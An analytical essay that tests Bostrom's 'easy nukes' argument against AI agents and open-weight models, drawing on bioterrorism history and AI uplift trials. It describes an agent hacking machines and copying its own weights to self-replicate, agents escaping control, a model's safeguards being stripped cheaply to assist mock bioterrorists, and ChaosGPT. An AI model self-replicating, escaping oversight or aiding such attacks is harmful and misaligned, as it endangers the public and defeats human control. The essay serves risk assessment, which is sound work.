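# Does the "Easy Nukes" Argument Apply to Releasing Autonomous AI Agents?

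## The easy-nukes thought experiment and the premises it needs

The "easy nukes" argument is about a world in which almost anyone could cause mass destruction cheaply and alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built it around an imaginary nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He concluded that civilization would probably not survive such an invention under present forms of policing and international order, because a small fraction of people would use the bomb regardless of the consequences to themselves. Others have since applied the argument to engineered pathogens and to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each step. How well the argument applies to these cases depends on which features of the imaginary bomb produce the disaster.

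### Szilard's discovery, with the physics changed

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Scientists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom's thought experiment changes only this fact, so that sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass sets off a nuclear explosion, and Szilard realizes this.

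Szilard first tries secrecy, asking the few physicists most likely to have the same idea not to publish. Few will agree unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the knowledge. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive student could have the insight that took genius in 1933. So Szilard turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and the two write to President Roosevelt. The real government responded with the Manhattan Project, but in the thought experiment it tries to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, without being able to tell the public why.

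The ban fails too. The government has to close university physics departments and dismiss staff and students, who then try to guess the secret. Some guess correctly, and some of those tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban publishes the method on principle. Laboratory employees leak details by accident, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. Bostrom explains in a note that when many people can each take a step alone, the chance that at least one does approaches 100 per cent as their number grows. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one did so would be about 95 per cent.

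The remaining option is to control the materials. No government can eliminate metal. It could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain on the ground for a long time, and some people would hide batteries and magnets before the police came for them. Bostrom thinks the political will for such measures would probably exist only after nuclear explosions in a few cities.

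He gives the story two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists, people with grievances and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. The survivors leave the towns and live without electricity or glass, under a regime of informants, house raids, continuous monitoring and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic ending, public order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb from the scrap. Knowledge of how to make the bomb still survives, so the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

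Real bombs do not work this way, but the thought experiment is persuasive only if nobody could have known that in advance. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues that nobody could in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, wrongly predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. The energy itself does not make a bomb expensive either. Nielsen estimates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion costs about $50,000 wholesale and that an American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

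He also considers the natural objection that if there were an easy way to cause such destruction, chance would have hit on it long ago and nobody would be here to discuss it. He answers that chance explores only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics can search in the right place. That seems correct, but it shows only that humanity can't rule such inventions out, not how common they are.

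### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

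That condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. Murder, for example, continues in well-run countries that try hard to prevent it. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance and no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital national security interests. Third, people and states have varied motives. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

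Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and a smaller catastrophe might be enough. The threshold is still so high that a technology could kill ten million people and fall far short of it.

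Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether his hypothesis is true, and adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open and proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, because if technology devastated civilization but did not end it, that would fit Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting Nielsen's. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a continuum.

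Someone can also accept the hypothesis and still deny that AI agents are the black ball, so showing that they are requires evidence about agents themselves.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the acts of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Many people would be able to cause the devastation, but few would want to.

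In Type-2a, "safe first strike", by contrast, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have ordinary reasons to do it. The example is a hypothetical Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect, so neither superpower can be sure of retaliating. Both sides know that whoever strikes first will survive more or less intact, and the fear of being struck first could be enough to start the war. The danger depends on incentives that would move a normal government, because if only one in a million actors in that position would strike, a handful of nuclear states would be no great worry.

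In Type-2b, "worse global warming", no single actor can do much damage, but many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that the same amount of driving and felling trees causes 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Type-0, "surprising strangelets", is an accident. A physics experiment unexpectedly starts a process that destroys the planet by converting ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical exotic form. Bostrom requires that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they believed the benefits would outweigh the harms. If rivalry had pushed them into taking a risk they could see, he would count the case under Type-2a. He also notes that one could regard Type-0 as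 the limiting case of Type-1, where the number of ill-intentioned people needed to cause devastation falls to zero.

The types differ in who acts and why, and one technology can fall under several of them. For example, nuclear weapons appear in three of the stories above or their variants.

### Ease against destructiveness

How easy a weapon must be to make before it counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much destruction it can cause. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and that world is certainly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. That might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. The same effort would be enough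 if it produced a pathogen that could kill billions from one point of release, a case he calls "moderately easy bio-doom".

So a technology can qualify by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. "Moderate" harm here includes the loss of a city. One person with a simple recipe for a hydrogen bomb could hardly build hundreds of bombs and carry them undetected to hundreds of cities. But hundreds of people could each destroy a city, and Bostrom stresses that they would not have to coordinate or even know of one another.

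A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *civilizational vulnerabilities*, treats this trade-off as expected harm, the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This reading is convenient, but it doesn't quite match Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, which requires that a technology make devastation extremely likely. A technology with a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as one that is certain to kill 15 per cent of humanity, but only the second meets this requirement, though inventing the first would also be terrible.

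Under this definition, the number of attackers required rises steeply as the harm per act falls. Reaching 1.2 billion deaths takes about 1,200 successful acts if each kills a million people, but about 1.2 million if each kills a thousand. Fewer might be enough if the attacks hit the world's main cities, since the economic criterion might be met much sooner.

### Five premises

Bostrom does not set out the Type-1 argument as a numbered list, but his story relies on five conditions.

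1. **Low cost.** An individual or small group can afford the act, and its ingredients are too common for anyone to withdraw them.
2. **Low skill.** Once the method is public, people without rare expertise can carry it out.
3. **Great harm per act.** Each success destroys something on the scale of a city, or more.
4. **No way to undo or block the act.** Nobody can reliably stop it beforehand, and nobody can contain or reverse the damage afterwards.
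5. **Enough willing people.** Some of those able to act would do so despite the consequences for themselves, and there are enough of them, given the harm each can do.

The conclusion is that, while the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, devastation is extremely likely.

A simple product shows how the premises combine. Let *N* be the number of people who have the means and the skill (premises 1 and 2), *q* the fraction of them who are willing (premise 5), *s* the share of attempts that nobody blocks, and *h* the harm per successful attempt that nobody manages to reverse (premises 3 and 4). Total harm is then roughly

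*N* × *q* × *s* × *h*.

A large factor can make up for a small one, which is the trade-off between ease and destructiveness again. But if any factor is close enough to zero, the total stays small however large the others are. Showing that an act is cheap and simple only raises the estimate of *N*.

The formula is crude because the factors affect one another. Bostrom expects the first attack to give more people the idea, which would raise *q*. It would also frighten governments into action, which should lower *s*. And the total harm need not be proportional to the number of attacks. The hundredth ruined city may harm civilization more than the first, because fewer intact places remain to send help.

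Real nuclear weapons are a case in which only the first premise fails badly. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude device with a better than even chance of knocking down the World Trade Center would take about a dozen kilos of plutonium-oxide powder, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware shop. Nielsen, who retells the conversation, adds that there is no known easy way to make the powder and that its distribution is under international control. If Taylor was right, design skill was a weaker barrier than most people assumed. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no non-state group appears ever to have had one, mainly because a single necessary material is scarce.

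Without the third premise, the thought experiment describes something like arson, which is cheap and requires no special skill, and which some people have always been willing to commit. Arson kills people, but it does not threaten civilization.

The fourth premise depends on the world's defences as much as on the technology, so an act can satisfy it in one year and not in another. Bostrom says that vulnerabilities can open and close. The period of easy nukes, for example, ends if somebody finds an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Nielsen makes a related point about what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and hugely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to govern. He once thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology settled whether such recipes exist. He now thinks accidents of history matter too, since whether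 a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems of those exposed to it.

The threat of punishment does not undermine the fifth premise. The apocalyptic residual consists by definition of people who would act despite being punished, so Bostrom regards deterrence as inadequate even if the police caught every offender. The number of such people is an empirical question, and his argument needs only that there are enough of them, given the harm each can do.

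### Agents, open weights and release

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings (by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. In practice, ordinary software called a harness connects the model to tools. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the process repeats.

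Some companies keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. Others publish the weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. In its glossary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "open source" for models whose code, training data and documentation are also available on free terms. Someone can launch an agent without those extras. The Singapore group estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability.

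Agents look most like a self-spreading weapon when they can replicate autonomously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself independently, and divides it into exfiltration (roughly, getting out) and adaptation (coping with the new surroundings). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the agent to deploy a complete working replica, including weights, application code and the software they run on, to other machines without human supervision.

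In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave an agent on the first a single prompt. The agent found a security hole in a web application on the second machine, extracted login details, copied over its weights, its harness and the prompt, and started the new copy. That copy attacked the third machine in the same way, and the chain continued to the fourth with no human help. The researchers had made the targets easy to attack. Each had one known kind of flaw, no defensive layers and a processor large enough to run the model. An AI worm is malware of this kind, which spreads by itself and uses a language model to decide how to reach each new machine.

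Agent release here means deliberately launching an agent that no person or company then directs or takes responsibility for. The agent does not have to replicate. For example, a person could start one on a single rented server, give it money and a goal, and walk away. AI developers also speak of releasing a model when they make it available to others. To avoid confusion, putting a model's parameters on the internet is called weight publication here.

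Publishing a model's weights resembles putting the glass, metal and batteries on sale, and releasing an agent resembles setting off the bomb. Anyone who can run a capable model can release an agent, but only a developer that has trained such a model can publish it. Publication doesn't itself launch an agent, and it has real benefits, since researchers can study and adapt the model. It is also hard to reverse, and Bengio and colleagues of the Singapore group warn that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are out. Although nobody can recall the weights, it may still be possible to stop a particular agent that uses them, so Premise 4 needs separate evidence for publication and for release. The comparison is imperfect because a company decides whether to publish its weights, while nobody decided that metal should be common.

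Air and colleagues distinguish deliberate release, in which people deploy self-replicating agents on purpose, from escape, in which an agent copies itself elsewhere on its own initiative. Escape is harder because the agent has to steal or recreate its own weights, and the most capable models may need specialized and expensive hardware. A person who launches an open-weight model has already downloaded the weights and can supply the machine. The barriers to escape may weaken as small models improve. Once copies are spreading, the two cases look much alike from outside, and there is "no single off switch" in either.

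For the easy-nukes argument, though, deliberate release and escape are different problems. Deliberate release depends on the variety of human motives, and therefore on premise 5. An escape doesn't require anyone willing to release an agent, so it could happen even if no one belonged to the apocalyptic residual.

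## How the argument was made about bioterrorism, and how it has fared

Before Bostrom, Bill Joy warned that technology would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the case in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that the weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials and large installations, which kept them mostly in the hands of states, while weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require little besides knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would make it worse, because an organism or machine that copies itself can go on multiplying after its release, while a bomb explodes only once. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

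In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that present civilization would last until 2100 at no better than even. One of his main worries was that a single person would be able to kill millions in one secret act. He also bet publicly that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in one event by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, so the outcome depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute. Even if it did, nobody has shown that anyone released it on purpose.

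In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that, after the attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. More than thirty years later, no terrorist has killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon.

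The missed dates are stronger evidence that the forecasters misjudged the timing than that the argument is wrong. The argument is only that disaster follows once mass destruction becomes easy, and its defenders can always reply that it isn't easy yet. But the history can show which obstacles have kept mass destruction hard and whether they are likely to last.

### Why one success could be enough

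In Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, a single five-person team could destroy civilization, and he thinks one probably would within a few years. He notes that Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

The harm from a contagious pathogen, unlike the harm from a bomb, doesn't depend on how much the attackers can build. A bomb destroys what is within its range, so destroying a second city takes a second bomb, whereas an infection can spread from each victim to others. If each infected person infects two others, the thirtieth round of infection alone contains about a billion people, although the attackers did no more work than for a much smaller outbreak. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, so the doubling can't continue indefinitely, but a single successful attack could still devastate civilization.

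What matters then is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If *n* groups try independently and each has a chance *p* of success, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If twenty groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, 18 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance, and 2 per cent if each has a one in a thousand chance. A few determined groups can therefore pose a fairly small risk or make catastrophe very likely, depending on how hard the task is for them. Aum is the best-documented case of a group that tried.

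### Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers might avert, but later decided they should hasten it. The cult had millions of dollars and was willing to spend them on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

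None of this produced a working biological weapon. In 1990 members released large volumes of liquid near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, even though they had seen no toxic effect when they tested it on mice. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult tried again with a different agent in 1993. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end.

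The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its attack on the underground killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) compared the cult's chemical and biological programmes, drawing on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Presenting the study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (quoted in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Specialists call this tacit knowledge, a skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied viruses and lacked this feel for bacteria.

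But a lack of tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks both failures most likely happened because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain. It had avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase. Difficulty getting a strain is more like the scarcity of plutonium than a lack of skill. Bleek adds that other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had obtained the right strain.

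He also attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be more competent. One group's failure is very weak evidence about *p*. The true chance of success could easily be 1 per cent, and could plausibly be 30 per cent.

### The hackathon with a modified Llama 2

Language models raised the possibility that a group could get expert advice without recruiting an expert. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested this on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published that year. They asked 17 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists and gave them one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic.

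Everyone had two versions of Llama 2. Meta's own version almost always refused openly malicious requests. Outside developers had further trained the other version, "Spicy", to answer anything, and it nearly always tried to help. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, while training Llama 2 from scratch would have cost an individual an estimated $3–6 million.

No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came very close. The model's invented references and other errors wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers, who had already worked out the answer privately, found that the modified model could guide a user through the most accessible route in half an hour if the user recognized its mistakes. They concluded from this that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards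 were.

The exercise is good evidence that safeguards on published weights can be removed cheaply, but it can't show how much the model helped. All 17 participants could use both models and search the web, and there was no comparison group with only a web browser, so nobody knows how far they would have got without a model. Gopal and colleagues reply that models make existing information quicker to find and easier to understand. That is plausible, but measuring the advantage requires a control group. The hackathon also ended at a plan, and Aum's experience shows that having a plan is not enough.

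### Controlled trials with novices

Researchers call the advantage that a model gives its user "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift so far, held at the research organization Active Site in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to learn a series of tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. The tasks used harmless materials, and staff gave no technical help.

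Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) without. On individual tasks the model users usually did somewhat better. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

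The main comparison is weak because so few people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that completing the whole series requires success at every task, so one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

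Even so, the result surprised subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), who had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to finish. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization whose staff include a co-author of the trial, reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat in response. They had been inferring danger from benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions on which models already beat most virologists.

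A computer-only trial from the same period had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only ten people did the written tasks, alternating between the two conditions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact multiple.

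The two trials' results are compatible. Models can help people with tasks that require knowledge and reasoning, but in mid-2025 much of that advantage disappeared when people did laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Neither trial tested Bostrom's scenario, however. Each participant at Active Site worked alone for at most 156 hours. Bostrom supposes five semi-skilled people working for a year, which would be about 9,000 hours if they worked full time. A technology can therefore be far too hard for a beginner working alone and still be "moderately easy" in his sense. But the trial also made the task easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to find for itself.

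### What newer models have changed

The trial's models are now well over a year old, and what to expect from newer models depends partly on why these did poorly. If novices failed because they lacked hands-on practice, better advice would help only a little. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, for the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, assembling pieces of DNA.

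The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces, and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate was 41 per cent among those 29, compared with 21 per cent among the 56. Many participants had therefore already failed at a step done entirely on a computer, often after bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

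This makes a larger effect likely in a new trial, though it doesn't establish one. It also fits a puzzling result from the original trial. The model group did better at every tracked step except final completion of this task, perhaps because bad advice cancelled out the good.

SecureBio has also challenged the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They contend that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. The Active Site trial supports them on one point, since more novices grew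 cells without a model than the researchers had expected. It is harder to judge whether basic skills are enough, because proving it publicly would mean publishing the path to misuse.

Aum's history suggests that the group lacked judgement at least as much as manual skill. The members who ignored the mouse tests needed somebody to tell them that their product did not work. A language model can give that kind of advice through a screen, so better models may erode this part of the barrier faster than the manual part. Machines are also starting to do some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA.

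There is still little direct evidence of what novices can do with current models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model. Beam helped less, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The participants did no laboratory work, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either adds to a web search. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

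Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was under way, and proposes running such trials about twice a year, after release if necessary. Testing after release can work when a company hosts the model and can tighten its safeguards later, but not once the model's weights are public. METR accepts that its proposal doesn't cover releases that nobody can roll back.

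### The record on each premise

**Premise 1, low cost.** Aum's bioweapons effort did not fail for lack of money, and $200 was enough to strip the safeguards from Llama 2. The premise also requires ingredients too common for anyone to withdraw, and the history on that point is more reassuring. Aum was rich and determined, but fear of being traced apparently kept it away from suppliers who could have sold it what it wanted. Gopal and colleagues warned in 2023, however, that the tools for assembling viruses were becoming easier to get. The Active Site trial did not test whether people could get the ingredients, since the organizers provided everything.

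Doubt about **Premise 2**, that an attack takes little skill, has been the main reason for comfort, but that reason is weakening. Only about 6 per cent of novices finished a simplified series of tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI, but much of the bad advice came from models that are already obsolete. Releasing an AI agent takes no manual skill, so the same barrier may offer less protection there. Skill is only one of several obstacles to a biological attack, though. In a survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold is also well above the upper end of the 2025 estimate.

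**Premise 3, great harm per act.** Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so a self-spreading pathogen can clearly do enormous damage. A pathogen that could kill billions and that a small team could make remains hypothetical. Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the scientific literature did not yet contain any virus particularly likely to start a new pandemic if released, except one that is largely out of reach for non-state groups. They gave the virus in their own exercise about a 95 per cent chance of failing to spread, because most people have some immunity to its descendants. A single discovery could make the premise true, even if terrorists became no more skilled.

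**Premise 4, no way to undo or block the act.** This premise has the most support of the five. In 1990 Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The arrests frightened the cult into dismantling its weapons facilities for a time, but the police did not discover the programme. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples but did not test them until after the attack on the underground two years later. Undoing the damage is also slow. Covid-19 spread around the world within weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year.

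**Premise 5, enough willing people.** Aum shows that such people exist and can organize. Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt of the same kind, the anthrax letters mailed to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Five people died, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would not have needed an AI model to teach him. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills to assemble a virus from one well-known family. None of them is known to have deliberately started a pandemic.

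That last fact offers little comfort. If one skilled person in a million tried each year, a group of 30,000 would produce an attempt about every 33 years, so a few decades without one would be normal. If AI raised the number of capable people to 30 million, the same rate would produce about 30 attempts a year. But the new group might be more or less willing to try than the old one, and scientists may have refrained partly because they knew of nothing worth releasing.

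## The case that releasing AI agents creates an easy-nukes world

In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether language models were becoming Bostrom's easy nukes. Open alternatives to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had soon appeared online, and some could run on a home computer. Somebody had also launched ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. It did no damage, but the contributor saw its maker as the kind of person who just wants to see what would happen. The contributor was worried about later systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

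The contributor feared that a future ChaosGPT would give its owner exactly what he asked for, unlike the genie in the common AI comparison, which grants wishes too literally. If so, solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend, would not be enough, because somebody could always build an AI without the constraints. One reader replied that if everyone had a button that could destroy all life, somebody would press it within hours. That is more extreme than Bostrom's story, in which one person can destroy a city but ruining civilization takes hundreds of people.

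Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, has made the same comparison. In *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre report that he likened publishing large models to letting people pick up a nuclear bomb at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops. Mcmurchie wrote in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (November 2026) that if nuclear weapons were on sale on every corner, "we'd be in ruins". Neither remark explains how publishing a model would lead to devastation. Other writers have tried to explain this, and their explanations differ.

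### Careless owners, hostile owners and cheap weapons

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is mainly about people losing control of an AI. In August 2024, its author asked several safety researchers why nearly all work on control focused on models inside the leading companies. They usually answered that those models are the most capable, so problems will appear there first and there will be time to stop similar models from being published.

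The author thinks this could fail because a company might keep quiet about what it found, researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning, and governments have not committed to act on one. Other companies might also keep publishing. The author argues that if the public has even one powerful open model, the risk is roughly the same as if every model in its class were open.

Events since then support the last two points. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. The warning time is also short. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security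 Institute, found that the leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat treats AI mainly as a designer of weapons rather than as a weapon itself. His argument, which he calls "Proliferation by Default", is that AI will help people design cheap and very lethal weapons, and that the price of AI capable of this will keep falling, so almost anyone will be able to cause mass destruction unless governments intervene first. He expects the largest effect on weapons that depend mainly on expertise. Even with free advice, a nuclear programme would still have to pay to enrich uranium, but biological and cyber weapons have no comparable expense. He believes that technical help would have made Aum Shinrikyo's weapons "many orders of magnitude more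 lethal". That is too confident, given how much the cult bungled and how much trouble it had getting a dangerous strain.

Choussat's sequel, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* (November 2025), explains why the price should fall. He estimates that better chips and training methods roughly triple the effective computation a dollar buys each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $4 million in five years. So even if the leading companies never published their weights, more and more groups could train a dangerous model or steal one from a careless developer.

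He finds cryptography a better comparison than nuclear weapons. The American government kept a near-monopoly on advanced codes while using them required very expensive machines, and lost it when ordinary computers could run them. But cryptography mostly protects people, so its spread was largely a benefit. This history supports his claim that governments struggle to keep a monopoly on software. Whether the spread of AI would be disastrous depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

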